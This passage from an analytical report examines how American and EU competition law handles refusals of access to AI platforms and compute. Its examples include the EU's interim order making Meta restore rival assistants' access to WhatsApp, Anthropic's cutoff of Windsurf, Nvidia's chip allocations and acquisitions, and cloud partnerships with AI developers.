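Anthropic supplies models to coding tools such as Cursor and Replit, which compete with its own Claude Code. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own tool. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that the company had moved compute to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a capacity shortage during a training run, or a change in what users were asking for, could also have caused the complaints.

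## When must the owner of a platform let rival AI services in?

A developer that could prove its supplier gave it worse service would still have to show that the supplier had a duty to serve it. American and European competition law generally let a firm choose its customers and turn competitors away, but courts in both places have made exceptions for firms that control a bottleneck. These exceptions have narrowed in the United States since 2004 and widened in the European Union, where the European Commission ordered Meta in June 2026 to let competing AI assistants back onto WhatsApp.

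### American law on refusing a rival

The American exceptions began with a case about the railways of St. Louis. Early in the twentieth century, 24 lines met there, and 14 of the companies jointly owned the railway bridges over the Mississippi, the ferry and the connecting tracks. Nobody else could practically build another route through the city. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court accepted that a unified terminal could benefit the public and did not insist on breaking it up. It ordered the owners to let any other railway join as a co-owner on reasonable terms, and to give railways that preferred not to join much the same terms of use.

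Lower courts developed this into the essential facilities doctrine. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a newcomer selling long-distance services needed AT&T's local telephone network to reach its customers, and AT&T refused some of the connections. The appeals court in Chicago required four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
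4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI met the test. The fourth condition matters most for a crowded resource, because an owner with no room left cannot feasibly share it.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) reached a similar result without relying on the doctrine. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. In 1978 it stopped, and it then refused to sell its lift tickets to Highlands even at the full retail price. Highlands's market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the jury could conclude that the larger company had given up sales and goodwill to weaken a smaller rival. The profit-sacrifice test is based on this reasoning.

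The Court retreated in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. A customer of one competitor sued, claiming that Verizon was filling its rivals' orders late or not at all to discourage people from switching. The Court found no antitrust violation. It wrote that *Aspen* was "at or near the outer boundary" of liability, and that Verizon had never chosen to sell this kind of access. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, would require judges to set prices and terms, and might help competitors collude by making them negotiate. It neither accepted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine, but saw no use for it where a regulator could already compel access.

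Such cases have been hard to win since then. Facebook once barred outside apps that duplicated its core functions from using its developer interface. A coalition of states led by New York sued, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that their complaint about this policy did not state a valid antitrust claim.

Another appeals court ruled on a similar dispute, *AliveCor v. Apple*, in January 2026. The medical device company AliveCor had built a feature using heart-rate data from the Apple Watch. A year later Apple changed the algorithm that calculated the data, stopped sharing the old version's results, and added its own feature for detecting irregular heart rhythms. AliveCor said it could no longer detect a common heart disorder with confidence. The court treated this as a refusal to deal and found for Apple because AliveCor had not shown that any exception applied.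 But the court seemed to recognize two exceptions, one for ending a profitable relationship, as in *Aspen*, and one for essential facilities. Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues call the second troubling in *Antitrust Antidote* and point out that other courts have accepted only the first.

Three health food makers lost a case in New York the following month. They had used a plant-based fat substitute called EPG until the company behind David protein bars bought EPG's only producer, which then stopped supplying them. Wong-Ervin and colleagues report that, although the three had lost their only source of the ingredient, the court dismissed the case because they had not shown harm to competition in any properly defined market.

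Wong-Ervin and colleagues also set out the economic case against forced sharing. They argue that a determined rival can often find a way around a supposedly essential facility, especially in fast-moving technologies. They quote the economist Dennis Carlton, who argues that a court ordering access has to regulate prices without a regulator's expertise, and that the two firms would already want to cooperate if cooperation were efficient. This second argument assumes that the owner can collect its share of the gain through the price it charges. It can fail for the same reasons as the Chicago argument about a single monopoly profit, for instance when a customer might grow into a competitor. Carlton's point about prices is harder to answer, and it came up again in the WhatsApp dispute.

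### From newspaper vans to car dashboards

European law started out closer to *Aspen*. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the European Court of Justice ruled against a chemical company that wanted to make a tuberculosis drug itself and so stopped supplying the raw material to an existing customer.

The Court set a much stricter test in *Bronner* (1998). The Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* sold less than 4% of the country's daily papers. Its publisher, Oscar Bronner, asked to use the only nationwide home-delivery service, which belonged to a group with nearly half of the market. The Court held that refusing would be an abuse only if the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asked, the refusal had no objective justification, and the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner's claim failed because newspapers could also be delivered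 by post or sold in shops and kiosks. To rule out a second delivery network as a potential substitute, he would have had to show that it would lose money even for a publisher as large as his rival, not just for a small newspaper.

The Court has since excluded several situations from this test. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, lists those where a firm grants access on unfair terms instead of refusing it, and those where a firm controls publicly funded infrastructure it doesn't own.

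*Android Auto* (February 2025) added another exception. Google's Android Auto shows phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Google refused to make it work with JuicePass, an app from the energy company Enel for finding and booking charging points. Drivers could still use JuicePass on their phones, so Enel would have struggled to show that Android Auto was indispensable, as *Bronner* requires. The Court held that Enel didn't have to show this, because Google had developed the platform for third parties to use.

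Google could still refuse if the app would endanger the platform's integrity or security, or if the connection was technically impossible. If the only obstacle was a missing software template, Google had to create one within a reasonable time and could charge for it where appropriate.

In September 2026 the Commission included this exception in new guidelines on how dominant firms may treat rivals. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) explains that if a dominant firm develops an input for others, such as an API, restricting access to it may be abusive even if rivals could do without it. Skadden's *New EU Dominance Guidelines Target Rebates, Self-Preferencing And Digital Platforms* (2026), also from a law firm, criticizes the guidelines for relying more on presumptions of harm and less on whether the conduct would exclude an equally efficient competitor.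 The previous section's example, in which an inefficient rival kept prices at 4, is a reason to accept some of that change, although presumptions also make it easier to punish conduct that harms only a competitor.

### Meta closes WhatsApp to other assistants

The WhatsApp for Business API connects a company's systems to Meta's messaging service, so that an online travel agent, for example, can answer customers there. According to Schrepel, who cites the Commission's full decision, Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. The assistant Luzia launched on WhatsApp in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in the autumn of 2024, ChatGPT that December and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024 Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies to users' questions. OpenAI reported that 50 million people were using ChatGPT through WhatsApp (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a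 Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*).

Meta had also built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 it changed its terms to bar general-purpose AI assistants from the business API. The ban applied to new providers at once and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw their assistants, which left users with Meta AI.

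Italy's competition authority, which acted first, had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp without users asking for it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes how, on 25 November, the authority extended the case to the new terms and began proceedings to suspend them, noting that AI assistants were growing exponentially and that Meta had exclusive access to an enormous number of users. It imposed interim measures in December. Brazil's authority also opened an investigation, and by February both countries had secured exemptions from the ban.

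The European Commission opened a case on 4 December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026. On 4 March Meta lifted the ban but began charging the assistants for each message they sent. Schrepel puts the fee at between €0.0490 and €0.1323, depending on the recipient's country. At those rates, sending one user ten replies a day would cost an assistant about €15 to €40 a month. In April the Commission told Meta that the fee seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had. Meta then offered a month of free access from 13 May while the two sides discussed a settlement.

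On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025, including free replies. Meta has five working days to comply and could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover if it doesn't (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

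These are interim measures, which the Commission can impose without finally deciding whether Meta broke the law. It needs to show only an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power once before under the current rules, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. An AI start-up could go out of business long before an ordinary case ends. Kirkwood cites a study that found ordinary investigations last almost four years on average, and the case over Google's shopping service took seven years to reach a decision and another seven on appeal.

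### Meta's three defences

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarizes the three arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the March fee had given them meaningful access again.

Meta's first argument, made in February, was that the Commission was wrong to assume that the API was a key distribution channel for chatbots. This is somewhat persuasive, because anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser or install its app, and most of its users do. A court applying *Bronner* would probably have found that WhatsApp was not indispensable.

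The Commission avoided that test. According to Schrepel, it relied on *Android Auto* and stated that access did not have to be indispensable, because Meta had built the API for third parties and had kept it open to them since at least May 2022. It still had to ask whether the ban was capable of excluding competitors. Its press release emphasizes smaller companies and new entrants, and the case that the ban could exclude them is stronger than ChatGPT's figures suggest. OpenAI can reach people without WhatsApp, but a little-known assistant gains much more from appearing in an app people already use every day.

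Schrepel analysed 108 decisions and judgments on access to a dominant firm's inputs and found this reasoning new. Earlier cases, such as *Commercial Solvents*, treated a firm's past supply of the customer as one consideration within the law on refusals, whereas the WhatsApp decision uses the same kind of fact to determine which law applies. Schrepel found no other decision that cites *Android Auto* among 676 Commission decisions, so the courts have yet to confirm how far the exception goes.

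The argument about strain is the most important of the three, because protecting a crowded resource is the classic reason for keeping people out. According to Pinsent Masons, a WhatsApp spokesperson told Reuters that AI chatbots had put "a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support". This is plausible, because a person chatting with an assistant can generate far more replies than someone asking a shop about an order. The replies were also free, and users who pay nothing for a limited resource have little reason to use less of it, as on an open fishing ground.

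Ribera (2026), the Commission's competition chief, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that Meta had given no convincing justification for its policy changes. She added that the order required no new engineering, only that Meta go back to what it had been doing until January.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, since traffic that a system could carry last year may overload it next year. A better objection is that the ban was poorly designed to relieve strain, because it excluded a type of company regardless of how much traffic the company sent. A new assistant with a hundred users lost access immediately, though it would have added almost nothing to the load, while a large retailer could keep sending automated replies in bulk as long as it did not offer a general-purpose assistant. This was exclusion rather than crowding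 under the test used for the shared cluster, because the new assistant would have stayed shut out even if WhatsApp had doubled its capacity.

Meta could also have limited use without singling out competitors, by capping messages per account, making heavy users wait, or charging everyone by volume. It has since chosen to charge by volume. From 1 October 2026, businesses that use the API pay for replies beyond the first 1,000 a month for each number. Meta told the Mexican magazine Expansión (*Se acabó el WhatsApp gratis para las empresas*, 2026) that businesses had moved from simple replies to AI agents, and that the new prices would support the service and its infrastructure. If so, the cost of automated traffic may have been real all along, but Meta found a way to deal with it that did not depend on who sent the messages.

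A convincing defence would have needed to show, with figures, how many messages the assistants sent, which other users suffered delays, and why a volume limit would not have solved the problem. Competition authorities should take such evidence seriously, because a platform that really is full can't admit more traffic without making the service worse for everyone, including the rivals seeking access.

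The third argument, that the fee had restored access, depends on how high the fee was. A moderate fee could have rationed use of a busy system and paid for its upkeep. The Commission treated Meta's fee as equivalent to a refusal, and Ribera said it was too high for competitors to sustain.

Meta's later prices offer a rough comparison. Expansión gives the example of an online shop in Mexico whose monthly bill rose by 9,280 pesos because of 59,000 replies that used to be free. That is 0.16 pesos, or roughly one euro cent, for each reply beyond the free allowance. The March fee for AI assistants in Europe was 5 to 13 cents. Meta's rates vary by country, so this doesn't prove that the fee exceeded Meta's costs, but Meta would need to explain the difference.

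A fee that nobody pays also brings in no money, so it makes sense only if Meta benefits from the other assistants' absence, either because more people use Meta AI or because the system carries less traffic. The fee alone doesn't show which benefit Meta wanted, so Meta's weak evidence of strain on the system counts against it here too.

### Who pays for free access?

Meta said on the day of the order that it would appeal. In a statement reported in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), the company complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the many European companies that pay for it.

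That complaint was only partly true in June. Businesses paid for promotions, purchase notices and verification codes, but replies to customers had been free for everyone since November 2024, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp reply fees*. So the order gave AI assistants the same price for replies as any other business. The complaint became stronger in October, when Meta began charging for replies. The order preserves the old terms for assistants, so a small European shop may now be paying for replies that OpenAI can send for free.

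The problem Carlton described explains this outcome. To set a fair fee, the Commission would have had to study Meta's costs, which takes more time than an urgent order allows. It instead reinstated Meta's earlier price, which was quick but meant a fee of zero. Schrepel reports that no earlier Commission order against a dominant firm's abuse had set a price of zero, and that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful. A rule that assistants pay the same as other businesses would have given the same result in June and a better one in October. Meta could then have charged for heavy traffic without being able to set a price only for its competitors.

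The effect on investment is also in dispute. Schrepel recounts the Commission's answer that Meta could no longer argue that access would weaken its incentives, because it had already decided to invest and to let others in. This is reasonable for WhatsApp, whose API already exists, but it does not cover future platforms. If opening an interface to competitors means losing the right to close it, a cautious company may keep its next one closed from the start. Wong-Ervin and colleagues make the same objection to lasting duties to deal in general. However, Meta still has the good commercial reasons it had for opening the API, since businesses pay to send promotions through it. Whether the order will deter companies depends on whether they can still charge a reasonable price and set neutral limits after they open up, which the decision does not settle.

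The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, sees the case as an attack on a leading US company. Its *Why the EU's Push to Open WhatsApp to Third-Party AI Assistants Threatens* (2026) argues that dictating terms to Meta would stifle innovation in AI assistants and give foreign competitors an enormous advantage. Ribera replied to such criticism by noting that half of the companies that complained about Meta were American. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity all come from US firms, so the order helps some American companies compete with Meta.

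Meta filed its appeal at the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The appeal and the Commission's main investigation are both pending, so every finding against Meta remains provisional.

The outcome would probably have differed under the other tests. The table gives a rough assessment of how an excluded AI assistant's claim would fare.

| Test | Likely result for an excluded assistant | Main reason |
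|---|---|---|
| *MCI v. AT&T* | Loses | It can reach users through its own app or website |
| *Aspen Skiing* | Probably loses | Meta ended an existing relationship, but earned nothing from the free replies it gave up |
| *Bronner* | Probably loses | WhatsApp is useful but not indispensable |
| *Android Auto* | Wins, on the Commission's provisional view | Meta built the API for third parties and had let assistants in |

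Meta charged nothing for replies, so it gave up little revenue by ending them. As the *Aspen* row shows, this would help Meta in an American court, yet in Europe Meta had to restore the same free terms.

### Opening Android before anyone proves abuse

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places fixed duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, while an antitrust case begins after a firm has shut someone out. One duty is to give other companies free and effective access to the hardware and software features that an operating system controls. The Commission doesn't have to show that rivals need the access or that refusing it would harm competition.

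In July 2026 the Commission set out what Google must do for rival AI assistants on Android phones. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), the Commission found that competing assistants had trouble using voice activation and getting permission to take actions in other apps. Google's assistant, Gemini, can do both because Google built it deeply into Android. An assistant that users must open by hand, and that can't then book a taxi or send a message, is at a clear disadvantage. The order specifies which features Google must open to eligible companies.

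Google has appealed to the General Court. Macfarlanes expects it to argue that outside assistants with such deep access could expose users to malware and data leaks. Google has also asked for temporary relief, but public reports suggest this request concerns a separate order on sharing search data.

Congestion is much less relevant here than on WhatsApp. Voice activation and app permissions run on the user's own phone, so another company's assistant uses little or none of Google's capacity. Security is a more serious concern, because an assistant that can act in other apps might read private messages or spend money. Google can address part of this concern with a neutral rule, such as requiring every assistant, including its own, to pass the same security checks. But unlike the WhatsApp order, this one requires Google to build and maintain connections that rivals did not have before, and mistakes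 in them could create new risks.

### When a model developer drops a customer

Companies that sell access to AI models have cut off competitors too. Windsurf made a coding tool that ran on models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Anthropic was selling its own coding tool, Claude Code, at the time.

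Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly gave two reasons for restricting Windsurf's access to Claude. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, which was planning to buy Windsurf, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for customers it expected to work with for a long time. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July. Windsurf's customers soon had full access to Claude again. Compute had presumably not become plentiful in those few weeks, so Windsurf's likely owner seems to have mattered more than the shortage.

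Even so, American and European law probably would not have obliged Anthropic to continue supplying Windsurf. Windsurf could offer Google's and OpenAI's models, and its users could connect to Anthropic's models through their own accounts. Anthropic also had strong competitors, so it is hard to call it a monopolist. Under the European Commission's new guidelines, dominance is unlikely below a 40% market share, according to Mayer Brown.

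The answer could change if one developer's models became so much better that customers had no real alternative. Model developers build their APIs for outside companies to use, much as Meta did, so under *Android Auto* a dominant developer in Europe could not defend refusing a rival by showing that access was merely useful to it. The developer might have a stronger argument than Meta that its capacity is limited, because every request occupies chips that could be serving someone else. But it would still have to explain why it cut off one competitor instead of applying the same limits to all its customers.

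## Who decides which companies get AI chips and cloud capacity?

A handful of firms design AI chips, manufacture them and rent them out, and when they can't serve everyone, they decide which customers to supply. Export controls limit which countries they may sell to, but they are largely free to choose among permitted buyers. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, for example, it said it was short of compute, and it depended on suppliers that were choosing among their own customers.

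### Four concentrated markets

In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60% of the world's AI compute. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC earned about 71% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. SK Hynix had more than half of the market for high-bandwidth memory that quarter, according to Counterpoint Research, and Samsung and Micron supplied nearly all the rest. Cloud computing is less concentrated. Amazon received 29% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the same quarter, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group.

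A large share of compute doesn't by itself show exclusion. In the invented cluster, lab A held 60% of the hours when it was just submitting jobs faster, and only 20% when it was locking lab B out.

Market shares still help to show how much a refusal to supply would hurt, but the harm also depends on software. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) explains that Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, and that Amazon's equivalent works only with Amazon's. A developer that has written its code for one of these platforms would have to rewrite part of it to switch, so a competing chip is a poor substitute in the short term, whatever its market share.

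### What a shortage adds

A seller that turns away a customer normally loses a sale, but in a shortage the refusal costs it nothing because the next customer in line buys the chips at the same price.

Suppose a chip sells for $30,000, but supply is so short that buyers would pay $40,000. Anyone who gets one gains $10,000. The seller can ask for something in return, such as an order for its networking equipment, which connects the chips in a data centre. If that equipment costs $6,000 more per chip than a competitor's equally good equipment, the buyer still comes out $4,000 ahead. The competitor would have to cut its already lower price by another $4,000 per chip to win the order.

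Chicago School economists would ask why the seller doesn't charge $40,000. It may charge less to keep the goodwill of customers who will have more choice once the shortage ends. It may also want to deprive the networking competitor of the sales that company needs to cover its development costs. Both motives lead to the same price, but only the second is exclusionary.

AI chips have become more expensive to rent, but price alone doesn't decide who gets them. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026, cites a finding by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that the hourly price of Nvidia's H100 chips on one-year contracts rose 60% in a year.

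Nvidia has acknowledged giving AI chips to the customers it considers most likely to use them quickly, according to a Bloomberg report that Kirkwood (2025) cites in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*. This rule is reasonable because it keeps chips from sitting unused, but it favours companies that already have a finished building and a power connection. Nvidia also judges which customers qualify.

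Similar choices arise within companies. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Hindustan Times reports, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the company's formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important.

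### The Justice Department's questions about Nvidia

The US Justice Department began examining Nvidia's conduct under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the department had sent the company a subpoena, which Nvidia denied receiving. Officials were reportedly concerned that Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalized buyers who did not use its chips exclusively.

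The most detailed account of the inquiry since then is a Reuters report from October 2026, carried by NDTV and based on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said officials had explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Groq is a start-up that designs chips for running trained models. The officials also asked about Nvidia's acquisitions and investments, and whether it had pressured customers.

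| Subject | What officials have reportedly asked | Nvidia's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip allocations | Did customers get more chips if they also bought networking equipment and Groq processors? | Declined to comment on the October report |
| Groq licence | Did Nvidia structure the deal to avoid a merger review? | The deal shows the American system promoting innovation |
| Hugging Face | Would Nvidia gain control of a basic distribution point for AI? | The platform will stay open to competing chips and clouds |
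| SchedMD | The purchase is part of the inquiry, but the questions are not public | The software will stay open, with continued support |

These are all questions, and the department has not publicly accused Nvidia of breaking the law. In November 2026, hours after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, Semafor also reported an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. Semafor's report did not say what the investigation covers, according to NDTV Profit, so it doesn't corroborate the claim about allocations.

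Even Nvidia's sales records might not settle that claim. A customer who orders chips and networking equipment together may be able to start work sooner, and would then rank higher under Nvidia's rule about quick use. Such customers could therefore get more chips either as a reward for buying the equipment or because they were ready sooner. Investigators would need to compare customers whose data centres were equally ready but who bought their networking from different suppliers. Messages in which sales staff offered more chips in return for an equipment order would be stronger evidence.

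The inquiry into the Groq deal concerns a different possible offence. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, on terms Groq called non-exclusive, and hired Groq's chief executive and chief operating officer. CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* puts the price at $17 billion, while other reports put it at $20 billion. Such deals often escape the automatic review that an outright purchase would trigger.

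According to The Indian Express's *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*, the department has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information and could fine it, but would probably not require the companies to undo the deal. Groq still sells cloud services and was raising new money in August. But Groq, a potential competitor, has lost its leaders to Nvidia, which now has its own reason to promote Groq's processors. The deal fits the earlier model of pre-emption, but Nvidia is selling the processors, which a firm that only wanted to keep the technology off the market would not do.

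### Hugging Face and the Run:ai ruling

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download AI models, for about $12.93 billion. Around $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia says the site has more than 18 million users, at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*.

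The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million, so Nvidia presumably expects more than the site's current income. It could gain without excluding anyone, since wider use of open models would increase demand for chips. It could also gain by making competing chips harder to use. It could do this without removing any models, for example by testing new ones first on its own hardware or leaving the tools for other chips out of date. If some users left as a result, the lost revenue would be tiny compared with Nvidia's chip sales.

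Developers could respond by moving their models to another site, since anyone with a copy of a model can publish it elsewhere. This option limits Nvidia's power over the site much more than its power over chips. But a new site would have to attract both people who publish models and people looking for them, and each group prefers to be where the other already is.

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will support other companies' chips and won't require Nvidia's. A promise is weaker than a legal condition, especially once the chief executive who made it leaves. Authorities could reduce the risk by making neutral treatment a condition of approval and checking whether updates for competing chips arrive on time.

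Similar concerns apply to SchedMD, which Nvidia bought in December 2025. SchedMD maintains Slurm, the program that many research clusters use to rank jobs. Slurm is open source, so others could continue developing it if Nvidia neglected users with different hardware, though they would need engineers who know the code well.

The European Commission would first have to establish that it can review the Hugging Face deal. Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026) explains that at least two of the companies in a merger must normally each have more than €250 million in EU turnover, which Hugging Face does not. Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, was also too small when Nvidia bought it. The Commission still reviewed that purchase at Italy's request and approved it in December 2024, but Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review it.

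An EU court is due to rule on the challenge on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may find it harder to review the Hugging Face deal at a national authority's request. The ruling will concern the Commission's powers and won't determine whether either purchase harms competition. Ten civil society organizations have already asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal, and Bologa reports that regulators are examining Nvidia's promise of openness.

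### What the cloud partnerships required

The FTC's staff studied three partnerships between cloud providers and leading AI developers, using confidential documents from the five companies involved.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly reported investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's promised cloud spending | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

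Much of the money came back to the investor as payment for computing. One provider noted in an internal document that its risk was limited because it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

Under the contracts, at least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud. Some providers received confidential sales figures or had rights to use the developer's technology. All three providers were also building their own AI models, and one provider described its partnership as a bridge until its own model could compete.

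The staff identified two main ways these deals could affect access. A provider with a stake in one developer might restrict the compute available to other developers. The contracts could also keep a developer from using other clouds, which would deny those clouds a large customer they need in order to expand.

A simple calculation suggests when the first would pay. A provider that owns a fraction $s$ of its partner gains by refusing a competing developer if

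$$sL > m$$

where $L$ is the profit the partner would lose to that developer and $m$ is the provider's profit from renting to it. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. With a stake of that size, a refusal pays only if the partner would otherwise lose more than about 3.7 times the profit on the rental. This makes refusal unattractive when machines would stand idle. In a shortage, though, another customer will rent the same machines, so $m$ falls to almost nothing and even a small stake can tip the decision.

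The documents show that smaller developers were going without chips. One provider complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who received steep discounts. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) Another document from 2023 describes a growing number of start-ups that the provider could not serve because they needed chips in short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. Neither document shows that a provider turned start-ups away to protect its partner. Providers would find large customers with long contracts attractive even if they had no partner to protect.

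The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the documents date from no later than September 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's head, objected that the study was quick and "notably narrow in scope".

### Division of labour or foreclosure?

OpenAI agreed in 2019 to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. Microsoft then built it a supercomputer that no other customer could use. The companies reaffirmed the exclusive arrangement in 2023. In January 2025 they reduced it to a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer Microsoft new cloud business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025.

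By then OpenAI had signed cloud deals with Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, among others. The October agreement still left Microsoft's Azure as the only cloud that could sell API access to OpenAI's main models. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, though this promise did not bar it from using other suppliers.

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026), the law professor Jonathan Barnett argues that such partnerships divide labour efficiently, because cloud companies are good at supplying money and machines while developers such as OpenAI are good at inventing models. Few venture capital funds would have put billions of dollars into such a risky business. Without a partner like Microsoft, OpenAI might never have become a serious competitor to Google, and large platforms might have developed the leading models by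 themselves.

Barnett accepts that a company can use its control of one product to exclude an equally efficient competitor in another market. His example is Microsoft in the 1990s, which built its own browser into Windows and used restrictive contracts to block the competing Netscape browser's main routes to users. He doubts that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI excluded competitors in this way, since OpenAI was able to add other cloud providers and supply its technology to Apple. Microsoft also invested in competing developers, including Mistral and Inflection. Barnett writes that anyone who calls the partnership harmful should show how OpenAI could have entered the market as quickly on other terms.

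Anthropic raised billions from both Amazon and Google, so a developer could get money and computing capacity without promising to use only one cloud. But Anthropic's largest deals came after ChatGPT had shown how much demand there was for AI, whereas Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when the prospects were much less certain. Making Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud provider may have been fair compensation for that early risk, but the companies' decision to renew the exclusivity in 2023 is harder to justify.

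The division of labour is also less clear than Barnett suggests, since every provider in the FTC's study was developing models too. His best evidence, OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Google, shows that Microsoft did not permanently keep OpenAI away from other clouds. But it shows little about whether a small competitor of OpenAI could rent chips from Microsoft during a shortage.

OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft was providing, which gave both companies a commercial reason to loosen their exclusive contract. But American, British and European authorities were examining the partnership during the same period, and that may have made Microsoft more willing to change the terms. The end of exclusivity therefore does not prove that market forces alone would have been enough. On the available evidence, the partnership probably helped OpenAI enter the market, and its exclusive terms probably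 lasted longer than was needed for that.

### Rivals that rent to each other

In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* gives its size as more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic used the capacity to double the five-hour limits on its coding tool for paying customers. It also reversed a change from March that had made many subscribers' allowances run out faster on weekdays.

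The arrangement has since grown. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, for capacity at Colossus 1 and a second site. Anthropic put the maximum at $84.5 billion in a filing, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic can leave on three months' notice. Musk said in November that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts, more than 30 times the capacity of the original lease (Seyfferth, *Musk*, 2026).

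SpaceX had less use for Colossus 1 than its size suggests. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* likewise attributes the lease partly to a mix of chip types that made the site unsuitable for training Grok. SpaceX was also preparing to go public, and a large monthly rent would appeal to investors. The deal shows that a competitor will rent out machines it can't use well. It would be stronger evidence that rivals can get compute from each other if SpaceX had needed the capacity itself.

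Google's deal with Anthropic is a better test. Google and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to supply Anthropic with up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, although Google's own researchers were competing for compute and its Gemini models compete with Claude. But Google owns part of Anthropic, so it benefits from Anthropic's growth in a way it wouldn't from another competitor's.

Anthropic proposed leasing compute from Meta in June 2026, and by July the companies were discussing as much as $10 billion over two years, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, Anthropic in talks for potential $10 billion compute lease deal*. By October, Meta had decided not to supply Anthropic for now, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal.

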